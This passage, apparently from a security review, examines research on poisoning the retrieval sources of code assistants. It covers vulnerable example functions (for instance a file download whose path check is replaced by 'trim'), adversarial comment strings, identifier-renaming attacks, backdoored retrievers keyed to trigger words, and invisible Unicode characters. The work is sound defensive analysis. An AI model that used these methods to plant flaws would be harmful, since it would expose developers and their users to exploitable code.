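This leaves open whether a poisoned Python function can harm someone writing Java. A model can borrow from an example in another language, so an attacker might not need a separate entry for each language. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Across Programming Language Silos*, using nearly 14,000 programming tasks in 13 languages. For each task, they retrieved three examples from a collection in a single language, corrupted them, and measured how often the model's first attempt passed the task's tests.

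They corrupted the examples in four ways: reversing logical operators, changing branches, introducing syntax errors, and replacing names and constants or deleting keywords. They applied each change to every retrieved example that allowed it, so the test measures how far the damage spreads after retrieval, not how few poisoned examples an attacker needs.

Corrupted examples in one programming language also lowered success rates in others, but by less. Three multilingual models solved an average of 95% of the Python tasks with intact Python examples and 39% with corrupted ones, a relative drop of 59%. The same corruption cut the success rate in the other 12 languages by 16% to 23%. Corrupted Java examples cut the success rate by 53% in Java and by 17% to 37% in other languages, with the largest drops in Scala, JavaScript, Swift and Kotlin.

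Much of the drop in other languages came from losing the help that intact examples gave. Averaged over the 12 languages other than Python, the models solved about 58% of tasks with no retrieval, 66% with intact Python examples and 53% with corrupted ones. Corrupted examples therefore left scores about five points lower than no examples did, compared with 20 points lower for Python tasks. Zhu and colleagues think the models fall back on their own knowledge more readily when the example is in a different language. Two models trained mainly on Python were affected much more, and corrupted Java examples cut their results in the other languages by 34% to 78%.

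The kind of corruption also mattered. With Python examples, reversed logic lowered the multilingual models' average across all 13 languages from 68% to 45%, while syntax errors lowered it only to 60%. The models seem to take the logic from an example and write the syntax themselves.

That would matter for security, because many flaws are logic errors. A missing permission check in a Python example could plausibly carry over into Java, though a C buffer overflow mostly couldn't, since Java checks array bounds. But Zhu and colleagues tested models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and they measured whether programs gave the right answers. A program with a missing permission check can pass all of those tests, so it is still unknown how often such a flaw carries over from one language to another.

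## Can an attacker choose which vulnerability appears?

In the tests by Lin and colleagues, each poisoned entry was a function from a real project, so its task, language and flaw were already fixed. An attacker who wants a particular flaw in a particular kind of program may find no such function. For example, the only available function with a path traversal flaw, which lets users reach files outside the folder meant for them, might be one that unpacks archives. It would be a poor match for a developer who asks for a way to download log files.

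Gadey and colleagues designed CodePoisonRAG to let an attacker choose which vulnerability appears. The attacker writes a poisoned entry by taking a sound function for the expected task and adding the chosen flaw. With these entries in the knowledge base, the flaw appeared in the code for 80% to 93% of the targeted requests, depending on the model.

### What the attacker knows

The attacker doesn't know the victim's knowledge base, retriever, re-ranker, model, prompt or defences, and can't send the system test requests while preparing the poison. The attacker has to guess what developers will ask for, but doesn't need to guess how they will word it. For each expected task, the attacker plants at most one entry.

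The attacker then publishes the poisoned entries in a public repository or dataset. Gadey and colleagues suggest mixing them into a collection of vulnerability fixes, which a team might well adopt to make its assistant write safer code. The attacker does nothing more, and the poison takes effect only if a team copies the source into its knowledge base and a developer asks for one of the tasks the attacker expected.

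An attack counts as a success only if the search puts the matching poisoned entry into the prompt and the generated program contains the flaw the attacker chose for that task. A program with some other flaw counts as a failure. This test is stricter than the vulnerability rate that Lin and colleagues used.

The attacker has to choose a flaw that suits the task. SQL injection fits naturally into a function that queries a database, but path traversal doesn't, and the reverse is true of a function that reads files. The attacker therefore looks for a taint chain, a path from untrusted input to a dangerous operation, that only a check in the function blocks.

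### A file download without its check

One example from Gadey and colleagues is the Java function `downloadLogFile`. It takes a file name from a web request, appends it to the log folder's path, opens the file at that location and returns its contents.

The file name is the source, because anyone who can send a request can set it to anything. Opening the file is the sink. In the sound version, the name passes through a function called `securityCheck` on the way, which rejects names that would lead out of the log folder. The poisoned version calls `trim` at that point instead:

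Sound: file name → `securityCheck` → full path → open file

Poisoned: file name → `trim` → full path → open file

`trim` only removes spaces from the beginning and end of text. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so a name that begins with several such steps can lead out of the log folder and into another one, perhaps to a configuration file that holds the database password. `securityCheck` would have blocked that name, but `trim` leaves it unchanged, which completes the taint chain and again lets a stranger choose which file the program opens.

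The rest of the function stays the same, including its name, its input and the way it builds the path. It still matches a request for a log download and works for every ordinary log file. The replacement also leaves a call where the check used to be, so the code seems to process the file name before using it.

The change can be even smaller in C. In another example, the poisoned version of a logging function writes a message into a buffer with `sprintf` instead of `snprintf`, which removes the limit that keeps the message within the buffer's size.

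In a second stage, the attacker adds a false safety comment that fits the flaw, leaving the code as vulnerable as before. For path traversal, the attacker might claim that the function validates all file paths, and for cross-site scripting, that it escapes all output. Gadey and colleagues expected that words about security might make the entry a better match for requests that mention security, and that the claim might lead the model to copy the code without repairing it.

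### Results for ten types of flaw

Gadey and colleagues made 85 poisoned entries. They wrote the 65 Java entries by hand and used a language model to produce the 20 C entries, which they then checked for coherence. An attacker could probably automate much of this work. The researchers added the entries to the same 12,053 sound functions that Lin and colleagues had used, so the poisoned entries made up 0.7% of the total. A JINA dense retriever and a re-ranker chose three entries for each prompt.

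All 85 poisoned entries reached the prompt for the request they matched. The first of the two conditions from *PoisonedRAG* was therefore always met, so the success rate depended entirely on whether the model followed the entry.

The table shows how many programs contained the chosen flaw. For the column without poison, the researchers added secure counterparts to the knowledge base instead of the 85 poisoned entries.

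| Chosen flaw | Requests | Code Llama, no poison | Code Llama, poison without the false comment | Code Llama, full attack | Qwen 3.5 9B, full attack | DeepSeek-Coder-V2, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-20, user text used as a formatting template (C) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| CWE-119, reading or writing outside a buffer (C) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| CWE-120, copying into a buffer without a size check (C) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
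| CWE-22, path traversal (Java) | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| CWE-78, user text in an operating-system command (Java) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting (Java) | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| CWE-89, SQL injection (Java) | 10 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| CWE-94, running user text as code (Java) | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| CWE-502, unsafe deserialisation (Java) | 10 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
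| CWE-918, making the server fetch an address the user picks (Java) | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 25 | 77 | 79 | 68 | 68 |

Another language model, GLM-5.1, judged the programs and called one vulnerable only if it found a complete taint chain in the main block of code. A second judge model counted more successes among the same Qwen programs. GLM-5.1 still counted a response as vulnerable if it contained a vulnerable function followed by a safer version. That seems reasonable if developers copy the first block, but less so if they read the whole response.

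The judge also decided whether each program did the requested job. Gadey and colleagues do not report compiling or running the code, so their claim that the attack preserves the requested function depends on the judge's assessment. Some of the 79 programs might have failed immediately, and a developer would have thrown those away.

Unsafe deserialisation was the hardest flaw to plant, and the attack succeeded only half the time. Deserialisation turns stored or transmitted data back into objects that a program can use. Java's general-purpose tools for this rebuild whatever kind of object the data specifies, so an attacker can craft data that makes the program run commands during the rebuilding. A program avoids the problem by accepting only the type of object it expects. Gadey and colleagues think the success rate was low because models often replace the raw method with a typed or otherwise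 safer one. They give a similar reason for the failures with SQL injection, where models have probably seen a lot of code that builds queries safely.

This explanation is plausible, but a habit of repairing code would presumably vary between models, and all three produced the flaw for exactly 5 of the 10 deserialisation requests. Code Llama did so again without the false comment and with reworded requests. Perhaps five of the tasks called for a specific type of object and the other five didn't, but the researchers don't report whether the attack succeeded on the same five each time.

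### How much control the attacker has

Code Llama wrote the chosen flaw for 25 of the 85 requests with no poison in the knowledge base, so the full attack added 54. The increase varied widely by type of flaw. Cross-site scripting rose from 6 to 10, so an attacker would often have got that flaw without any poison. Path traversal, the flaw in the file-download example, started at 5 out of 10. The poison made the clearest difference for flaws that Code Llama seldom wrote on its own. Formatting-template flaws rose from 0 to 10, running user text as code from 1 to 10, and unchecked copying into a buffer from 0 to 5.

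These are the best evidence that an attacker can choose the flaw, but they leave a gap because each task had only one flaw, which the researchers picked to fit. A fuller test would plant a different flaw in each of several copies of one function and check whether the output changed to match. Many functions allow more than one flaw. `downloadLogFile`, for instance, could lack a check on who is asking or a check on the path. The high success rates suggest that a model would follow whichever version it was given, but nobody has shown this with different flaws in the same task.

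The baseline may not be a clean comparison, because the edits were probably larger than the file-download example suggests. Gadey and colleagues measured how closely Qwen's programs resembled the poisoned functions using CodeBLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that compares wording, syntax and data flow. The average was 0.59 against the poisoned functions and 0.17 against the secure originals. They treat the gap as a sign that the model followed the poison, but a gap this wide also implies that they had rewritten many of the functions well beyond the security check. If a poisoned function differed from its original by a single call, a program that resembled one would resemble the other almost as closely.

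They had also written the requests to describe the poisoned functions, so in the test without poison, Code Llama may have received safe but less relevant examples. The 25 flawed programs might be closer to what the model writes without an example than to what it writes with a relevant, safe one. With such an example, the baseline could be lower and the poison's effect correspondingly larger.

### The false comment did little

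The attack on Code Llama succeeded for 79 of 85 requests with the false comment and 77 without it, so nearly all of the effect came from the altered code. The two extra successes were both in SQL injection, which rose from 7 to 9 with the comment. That difference could easily be chance, because rewording the requests raised SQL injection from 9 to 10 and lowered two other types by one each.

The comment could add little, however, because the attack without it already succeeded every time for eight of the ten vulnerability types. It failed only three times for SQL injection and five times for deserialisation. The researchers ran this comparison only on Code Llama, the model most likely to copy retrieved code. The full attack failed 17 times each on Qwen and DeepSeek-Coder, and it might have failed more often on either model without the comment.

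Other experiments give some reason to expect an effect. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models from 2024 and 2025 to predict the output of short programs. Adding comments that contradicted the code lowered their accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) reports that misleading comments generated from buggy code did not help models repair it and could reinforce the mistake.

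A third experiment, in *Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), came closer to code generation. The researchers began a small model's answer with comments that a stronger model had written for the same problem. When the comments described a correct solution, the share of problems the small models solved rose by 17 percentage points on average. Changing the algorithm's name or one key step in the comments eliminated the gain.

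None of these three experiments tested security, and they differ from CodePoisonRAG in a way that may explain its weak result. In each of them, the comment was about something the model had to work out, such as a program's output or the right algorithm. A model that imitates a download function doesn't have to work out whether the path is safe, because the request doesn't mention safety. A comment claiming that path safety has been dealt with therefore doesn't change what the model would have written anyway. It could even backfire by reminding the model that paths need checking, although the results show no sign of that.

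### Requests that suited the poison

The set-up favoured the perfect retrieval result more than any other. For each poisoned function, Gadey and colleagues kept a request that described what the function was meant to do, and a good dense retriever should find a function from its own description. When Lin and colleagues tested the same family of retriever on sound code, the retriever returned the right function in its top five results 91% of the time.

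Gadey and colleagues paraphrased all 85 requests to test whether the exact wording mattered. The average similarity between request and entry fell from 0.77 to 0.72, but every poisoned entry stayed in the top three, and the attack on Code Llama succeeded 78 times instead of 79. So an attacker doesn't need to guess the developer's exact words. But the paraphrases kept the same meaning, and real requests differ in more than wording. A developer might want a download function that also checks the user's login and compresses large files, and another function in the knowledge base might match that request better.

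At the other extreme, only 8 of the 50 unanticipated requests retrieved poison. Gadey and colleagues drew these requests from CyberSecEval, a public security benchmark, and the requests matched neither the poisoned entries nor the sound ones. In most realistic attacks, the attacker would guess the task roughly right and would presumably get a poisoned entry into anywhere from 16% to 100% of prompts.

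The poisoned entries probably also faced weak competition from the sound functions. Fewer than a quarter of the sound functions were in Java, the language of most of the poisoned entries, and all of them came from vulnerability fixes rather than everyday code. A large company's code might contain a dozen functions that download files, all competing with the poisoned one for three places in the prompt.

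Retrieval also explains much of the apparent advance over the earlier attack. Gadey and colleagues compare the two attacks on four types of flaw, both with Code Llama, and report an average of 97% for CodePoisonRAG and 67% for the earlier attack. The 67% comes from Lin and colleagues' breakdown by flaw type, which gives vulnerability rates, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker got the flaw they wanted.

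Comparing only prompts that contained poison is more informative. For Code Llama with JINA, the earlier estimate of 79% vulnerable programs was about 50 percentage points above the baseline, and probably too high. CodePoisonRAG, which reached every prompt, added about 64 points. Once in the prompt, the purpose-built poison was therefore more effective than the borrowed kind, but the difference was smaller than in the headline figures. Writing a custom entry should help attackers most outside the laboratory, where they would seldom find a ready-made match.

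### Models that reason first

Gadey and colleagues switched off reasoning modes, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This affected only Qwen 3.5, because the other two models, Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, have no such mode. With reasoning on, Qwen might have detected the missing check on the file name.

*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) describes such a case with an older model, Qwen3-8B. The task included a list of supported algorithms, only some of which were secure. The version without reasoning confused the secure algorithms with the insecure ones and produced insecure code. The reasoning version first planned the requirements in words, kept separate lists, and rejected the unsafe algorithms. Lam and colleagues also found reasoning models harder to mislead with most of their changes to code and comments, though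 the models used two to three times as many tokens.

But reasoning is far from a reliable safeguard. *SecReason* (2026) tested several reasoning models on CWEval, a benchmark that checks whether generated programs work and are secure. Depending on the model, 13% to 36% of the working programs failed the security tests. In 17% to 67% of the insecure cases, the model had mentioned security terms in its reasoning but still produced insecure code. The models also tended to draft the code early in their reasoning and then return that draft.

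Those tests did not involve poisoned sources. A retrieved example gives the model a finished draft before it starts to reason, which could make the early-draft habit worse. Reasoning would probably still reduce the attack's 68 successes against Qwen somewhat. Security advice also reduced them, to 34, when the researchers added it to the prompt through a defence called CodeGuarder.

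## Can correct code lead a model to write vulnerable code?

In the attacks described so far, the planted code contained the flaw and the model copied it, so someone who inspected the knowledge base closely enough could in principle have found it. When the code in a poisoned entry is correct, inspection can't find the flaw there, because the vulnerability first appears in what the model writes.

Correct examples normally help a model write secure code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that agents wrote more secure web applications when a repository already held secure ones than when it held none. The attacker therefore has to add something to the correct code that outweighs this benefit.

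### A correct answer with a nonsense comment

*Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (Zeng, Go and colleagues, 2025) presents HACKODE, an attack that uses a comment in correct code to lead a model to write vulnerable code. The attacker finds an unanswered question on a site such as Stack Overflow and posts an answer with working, secure code. They choose a small change that would make the code vulnerable and add a comment near the line that would change. The code itself stays secure, but the comment contains a string of characters that means nothing to a person and makes the model likely to write the changed line.

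In one example involving DirectX, Microsoft's graphics software, the posted code copies a list of numbers into a space of the right size. The assistant's version copied one number too many, which caused a buffer overflow.

The attacker finds the string by running the model on their own computer, so they need the model's weights. A program works out which changes to the string would make the flawed line more probable, keeps the best one and repeats. The search starts from random symbols mixed with the fragment of code that distinguishes the flawed version, so a hint of the flaw may survive in the comment, although the code that runs stays correct.

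A string found this way might work in only one prompt. The attacker controls the posted answer, but not the developer's wording, the assistant's standing instructions or the template that joins them. HACKODE therefore first finds a string that works in one fixed prompt. It then keeps adjusting the string while randomly varying the rest of the prompt, until the model writes the flaw in response to three different prompts at once. On prompts the search had not used, strings from the first phase alone succeeded 32% of the time, and strings from both phases 58%.

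Zeng and colleagues tested 35 Stack Overflow questions, in Python, Java, C++ and PHP, that models could not answer unaided. The intended flaws were reading outside an array (11 questions), faulty validation (9), buffer overflows (6), infinite loops (5) and misused variables (4).

| Model | Questions with a working string (of 35) | Success of those strings on new prompts | Success on new prompts across all 35 questions |
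|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27 | 51% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 57% | 46% |
| Code Llama 7B | 33 | 64% | 60% |
| StarChat2 15B | 30 | 60% | 51% |

The reported success rate of 84% is the average of the first column of results, which appears to cover the prompts used in the search. The last column's average of 49% is therefore a better guide to what an attacker could expect from an unfamiliar assistant running the same model.

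The researchers also tried the strings on ChatChat, an open-source assistant that can look up Stack Overflow answers. To avoid publishing the poisoned answers, they put them on local web pages and had ChatChat search those. With Mistral, 23 of 28 strings produced the intended flaw, and with Code Llama, 23 of 33 did, for a reported average of 76%. The strings can therefore still work after a real application has handled the prompt. However, the application ran the same models the strings had been made for, and the test didn't measure how often a live search would return the poisoned answers instead of genuine ones.

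A person who opened one of these answers would probably notice the comment, because a line of gibberish looks odd on a public page even if it is short. The strings averaged 33 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Zeng and colleagues argue that this makes them inconspicuous, since they are only 3.4% of the prompt. The attacker is better protected by developers' habits, since many read only the finished code.

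Some models will also follow a comment written in plain English. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) put openly insecure instructions in code comments and gave the unfinished code to ten open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Between 77% and 92% of the results were vulnerable, compared with 2% to 5% for ordinary tasks without such instructions. The ordinary tasks were different ones, so the comments may not explain the whole gap. This is prompt injection, and a filter that looks for instructions has much more to detect in these comments than in HACKODE's string.

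It is unclear how well either kind of comment works on the best current models. *ShadowCode* (2024) demonstrates an earlier nonsense string that made GitHub Copilot write a command to delete files. But *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) reports that leading models have become resilient to adversarial comments in code. That paper is about finding vulnerabilities, and models may be less careful when writing code.

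### Changing nothing but names

An attacker can also rename identifiers instead of using comments, but HACKODE's method does this poorly. When Zeng and colleagues had it produce variable names for Mistral, it succeeded on 4 of the 35 questions, compared with 28 when it produced comments, because programming languages restrict which characters a name can contain.

Štorek and colleagues had more success with a different search. Their attack, XOXO, only renames a variable or function everywhere it occurs, so the program behaves exactly as before.

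Štorek and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Copilot with a web application built in Django, a Python framework. The attacker, a developer on the project with commit rights, removed the first word from the name of a setting that concerned raw database queries. When another developer then asked for a search feature, Copilot put the user's text straight into a database query, which allows SQL injection. With the original name, Copilot had used Django's safe methods. The attack also worked when the setting was in a different file, and Copilot's own filter for vulnerable suggestions didn't catch it. Štorek and colleagues reported the attack to GitHub and believe that this particular version no longer works.

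### Why a name matters to a model

A compiler uses names only to track what they refer to, so renaming them consistently doesn't change what the program does. But a language model predicts text from text, and names are some of the best evidence it has. For example, a variable called `trusted_input` suggests that the surrounding code doesn't need to check the input, whether or not that is true.

Names with no bearing on security can matter too, because the model may give two options nearly equal probabilities. Suppose that where a safety check could go, it gives a 52% probability to starting the check and 48% to moving on (invented figures). If it always picks the more likely option, it writes the check. A new name elsewhere in the prompt might shift the probabilities to 49% and 51%, and the model would then leave the check out. Assistants do mostly pick the more likely option. Štorek and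 colleagues found temperatures between 0 and 0.2 for the assistants where they could recover this setting, which controls how much randomness goes into each choice.

In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) found the same fragility with no attacker involved, by making small random changes to the request itself. In one case, replacing a comma with a letter made DeepSeek-Coder 33B leave out the check that stops an archive from unpacking files outside the chosen folder. For most words, only a few of the 18 changes they tried affected security, so an attacker has to search for a harmful one.

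The published XOXO cases look more like examples of this fragility than of code whose meaning misleads the model. After Štorek and colleagues arbitrarily renamed an unrelated function for welcome messages, GPT-4.1 wrote code that no longer checked for line breaks in text bound for a web header. An attacker can use a line break there to add their own headers. In another case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet left out the step that makes a username safe to show on a web page. Both programs otherwise worked correctly.

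### Searching for the harmful name

XOXO's search method, Greedy Cayley Graph Search, relies on the model's confidence in its own output. If the model writes the tokens y₁ to yₙ in response to code c, its confidence is the average log-probability of those tokens:

α(c) = (1/n) × Σ log p(yₜ | c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

An α near zero means high confidence. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so the method looks for renamings that lower α. It first tries single renamings and records the confidence after each. If one produces a vulnerable program, the search stops. Otherwise, it combines renamings, starting with those that lowered confidence most, because two renamings that each lower confidence usually lower it further together. In an invented example, if one renaming lowers α from −0.20 to −0.25 and another lowers it to −0.30, both together will tend to bring it below −0.30. A Cayley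 graph is a mathematical map of everything reachable by combining basic steps, which here are the renamings.

Štorek and colleagues tested eight models. Each prompt included three randomly chosen solved problems as context, and the attack could only rename things in those. It made the models write code that failed ordinary tests in 84% of the cases they had previously got right, typically after 20 to 500 queries. Getting them to write vulnerable code was harder, because the code had to pass every functional test but fail a security test. The average success rate was 52%, with 50% for GPT-4.1, 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about a quarter for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, the most resistant model. These attacks took an average of roughly 2,900 to 5,900 queries, depending on the model.

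The vulnerability results rest on few cases. The percentages imply a benchmark of 25 tasks, and only those that a model had first solved securely could count toward the attack's success rate. The attack therefore succeeded on 4 of 10 tasks for Claude and 6 of 12 for GPT-4.1. Claude's output can also vary slightly between identical requests, so a search over thousands of attempts might find an insecure answer that the renaming didn't cause.

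The confidence measure added little. On the six open models, plain trial and error produced vulnerabilities almost as often, and for one of them slightly more often, so an attacker evidently needs a great many attempts but not a sophisticated method. The attack on Claude also used trial and error, because Claude's provider doesn't reveal token probabilities.

Štorek and colleagues trained and measured only one defence, adversarial fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of the attack. The search still succeeded at least 87% of the time. They tested this on three small models that label code as defective or sound, so the result is weak evidence about large models that write code. They also considered stripping descriptive names from code before the model reads it, but this would remove information that the model needs to write good code.

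### Names chosen for what they suggest

The closest follow-up on newer models is *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It also changes only names, but it picks them for their meaning. The attacker has a coding agent change names throughout a Python file to fit a theme that makes a certain flaw more likely, such as the idea that stored data is trustworthy. A fresh agent then fills a gap in the file. If the result lacks the intended flaw, the renaming continues for up to ten rounds.

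The researchers started from files that agents had completed ten times without producing the flaw. They then compared the attack with random renaming, using six agents that all ran Qwen 3.5 27B:

| Agent | Random renaming | NameTrap |
|---|---|---|
| Aider | 20% | 56% |
| OpenCode | 18% | 31% |
| mini-swe-agent | 6% | 27% |
| Claude Code | 10% | 25% |
| Codex | 7% | 25% |
| OpenHands | 10% | 23% |

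Chang and colleagues list a rate of zero for the unchanged files because they kept only files that had not produced the flaw in ten attempts. Some of those files might have produced it with more attempts. Random renaming is the fairer comparison, and NameTrap's rate was 13 to 36 percentage points higher, so the meaning of the names has an effect beyond that of renaming itself. The Claude Code and Codex figures come from running those agents with a Qwen model, not with Anthropic's or OpenAI's models.

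Chang and colleagues also report that NameTrap did much better than XOXO on the same targets, and that none of seven code analysers found the intended flaws in the poisoned files. But the victim's agent was completing the poisoned file itself, filling a gap where the researchers had removed code. To be attacked this way, a developer would have to take an unfinished file from a stranger's repository and ask an agent to finish it. XOXO's poison was elsewhere in the project, which is closer to how an assistant normally uses retrieved code.

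### What each attack demands

| | HACKODE | XOXO | NameTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a reader could notice | A line of gibberish in a comment | One or a few new names, some of which don't fit | Names that imply data is safe or already checked |
| Where the attacker writes | A public question-and-answer site | The victim's shared code | A public repository |
| What the attacker needs | The weights of the assistant's model | A local copy of the victim's set-up and thousands of queries | Any coding agent |
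| Transfer | Half the strings survive compression of the same model | A separate search for each model | Works across models, according to its developers |

XOXO is the hardest to spot, because the successful attacks on GPT-4.1 and Claude each changed a single name in one or two places. A reviewer might still ask why a function for welcome messages now has a name unrelated to welcomes. XOXO also requires the most access, because the attacker must already be inside the project. The attacker must also predict what else will be in the prompt.

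Poison that contains no vulnerable code generally transfers poorly between models. A vulnerable example can affect any model that imitates it, and in tests by Gadey and colleagues, the same poisoned functions affected all three models. HACKODE and XOXO depend on how a particular model responds to a particular text, so a model update could make their poison useless. NameTrap probably transfers better because different models have learned similar associations with names.

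Nobody appears to have repeated HACKODE on models from 2026, or XOXO's full search on the leading ones. Edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged do still affect those models. When Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues restructured programs in this way (*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's success at finding a known vulnerability fell from 63% to 37%. But they tested how well models find vulnerabilities, and a model that misses one in restructured code won't necessarily write vulnerable code because of the restructuring.

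On current models, there is much stronger evidence that vulnerable examples lead to vulnerable code. Sun and colleagues gave five of these models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, programming tasks in real C and C++ projects. The models wrote secure code 35 percentage points less often, on average, when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure. In a separate test on web applications, flaws in existing code made little difference when they were of a kind that didn't apply to the new task.

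## Can the search step itself be compromised?

The attackers described so far could not change the retriever, so their entries had to match the request better than competing entries did. An attacker who can tamper with the retriever, or exploit how it processes text, may get vulnerable code into the prompt even when that code has little to do with the request.

### A retriever with a backdoor

Dense retrieval needs an embedding model, which teams often download rather than train themselves. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker publishes a tampered model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and presents it as an improved version of a familiar one. The model searches normally unless a request contains a word the attacker has chosen, in which case it ranks the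 attacker's code near the top. The attacker must also get that code into the knowledge base, so the attack works only if the same team installs the model and indexes the code.

A team could end up with a tampered model even if it chose a reputable one. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's username and the model's name. When an author deletes their account, someone else can register the username and upload a different model under the old name, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk*. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the problem and describes it in *Model Namespace Reuse*. It told Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but considers any organisation that fetches models by name alone still at risk. The problem affects models of every kind, and there is no public report of a backdoored code retriever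 in real use.

### How the training works

A retriever learns from pairs, each consisting of a request and the function that answers it. Training compares each request q with its own function c and with the functions from other pairs, and tries to make this quantity small:

L = −log [ exp(s(q, c)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, cⱼ)/τ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity, the sum covers all the functions in the comparison, and τ controls how strongly training separates the correct function from others with similar scores. L is small when the function paired with the request scores well above the rest.

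The attacker picks a common word, such as "file", and a rare word to act as the trigger. In every training pair whose request contains "file", they rename a variable in the function to the trigger. The retriever can then reduce its training loss L by learning to match "file" in a request with the trigger in the code, whatever the function does. It still learns ordinary search from the other pairs, which the attacker leaves unchanged.

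To use the backdoor, the attacker plants vulnerable functions that contain the trigger. Li and colleagues chose triggers that are rare in ordinary code but common in code with known vulnerabilities, so that they wouldn't look out of place.

### How often the backdoor worked

The knowledge base held about 22,000 Python functions, and the attacker added ten vulnerable ones, or about 0.05%. Li and colleagues tested three words, each found in 6% to 8% of requests. They compared their attack with two earlier retriever backdoors, BadCode and DeadCode. The table gives results for an attacker who could not see the knowledge base and used public code collections to choose which functions to plant.

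| Attack and chosen word | Requests with poison in the top five | Requests with poison in the top ten | Vulnerability rate, GPT-4o | Vulnerability rate, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 18% | 8% |
| BadCode, "given" | 0.2% | 0.6% | 21% | 23% |
| DeadCode, "given" | 4% | 10% | 22% | 24% |
| New backdoor, "given" | 51% | 66% | 41% | 39% |
| New backdoor, "file" | 39% | 56% | 30% | 24% |
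| New backdoor, "get" | 42% | 54% | 29% | 33% |

In the paper's headline result, vulnerable code reached the top five search results for 51.29% of requests containing the word "given", and GPT-4o then wrote vulnerable code for 41.44% of them. The paper's introduction attributes the 51.29% to an attacker who could see the whole knowledge base, but its results table lists it under an attacker who could not. Seeing the knowledge base did not consistently help the attacker. It lowered the top-five rate for "given" to 37% and raised the rate for "file" to 50%.

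The no-attack row is a doubtful baseline. DeepSeek-R1's vulnerability rate was three times as high with BadCode as with no attack, even though BadCode put poison in the top ten for fewer than 1% of requests. So little poison can't explain the difference, so the no-attack figures probably reflect a different mix of requests or noise in the judging. Compared with BadCode, the new backdoor raised the vulnerability rate on "given" by about 21 percentage points for GPT-4o and 16 for DeepSeek-R1, but on "file" it raised DeepSeek-R1's rate by only about 4.

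A language model judged which programs were vulnerable, and its judgments were noisy. Li and colleagues checked them against human reviewers' judgments on 100 programs written for "file" requests. The model flagged 71% of the programs that the reviewers considered vulnerable and passed 77% of those they considered sound. Those percentages imply that it flagged 48 of the 100, although the main result for the same set-up was 30%.

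Li and colleagues also did not measure whether the programs written for targeted requests did what the developer had asked. The planted functions only need to share a trigger with each other and don't have to serve the request's purpose, so some of the programs may have been useless as well as vulnerable.

The backdoor's main advantage is that a few poisoned entries can reach a large share of the targeted requests. When Lin and colleagues tested an attacker who could not predict requests, about 2,400 poisoned entries got into 9% of prompts. With the backdoor, ten entries got into 66% of the prompts for requests containing "given", which make up about 5% of all requests. This was easier because the prompts held ten examples instead of one, but the backdoor still used far fewer entries. A single planted function reached the top five results for 12% of "file" requests, and 100 functions did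 so for about 80%.

### What a team would notice

Li and colleagues measured ordinary search quality by mean reciprocal rank. Each request scores 1 if the right function comes first, 1/2 if second, and so on, and the measure is the average of these scores. On requests without the chosen word, the backdoored retrievers scored 0.66 to 0.67, compared with 0.61 for the clean one. The researchers suggest that the backdoor training taught the model to make finer distinctions. But most of the retrievers with the older backdoors also beat the clean one, so the improvement may come from how the researchers compared the retrievers. Either way, a team that checked only general search quality would see nothing wrong.

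*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) found much the same with agents that search repeatedly to answer general-knowledge questions. A backdoored retriever changed the agents' answer-quality scores by less than 2 points out of 100 on questions without the trigger, but the trigger lowered them by 19 to 31 points. One of the triggers was the ordinary word "author", so people could set off the backdoor unknowingly.

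Li and colleagues then tried three tools for detecting poisoned entries. Spectral Signature, which looks for functions whose vectors are statistical outliers, found none of the poisoned entries. Activation Clustering, which looks for a separate group of vectors, found 55% to 75%, and KillBadCode, which looks for words that are unusual in code, found 55% to 70%.

The researchers nevertheless conclude that existing defences miss the attack. KillBadCode never flagged the trigger, and it flagged the same words when the knowledge base contained no poison, so it had removed the poisoned functions by accident. That is a fair objection to KillBadCode, but the case against Activation Clustering is weaker, because for "get" it found 75% of the new poison, compared with 61% and 72% of the two older kinds. The researchers don't report how many sound functions each tool would have discarded, so it's hard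 to know whether a team could use the tools. Removing half the poison would also leave much of the attack intact, since five planted functions still reached the top five for about 30% of "file" requests.

### Characters that nobody can see

An attacker can also change what an untampered retriever returns by adding invisible characters to text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some with no visible shape, such as the one that joins several emoji into one. A developer can't see these characters in a line, but an embedding model may still process them, which would change the text's vector.

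Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli (2025), in *RAG-Pull*, used 382 hidden characters. Their attacker puts them in the planted code, the developer's request, or both. To reach the request, the attacker runs a website that rewrites prompts to improve them, and the developer pastes the result into an assistant.

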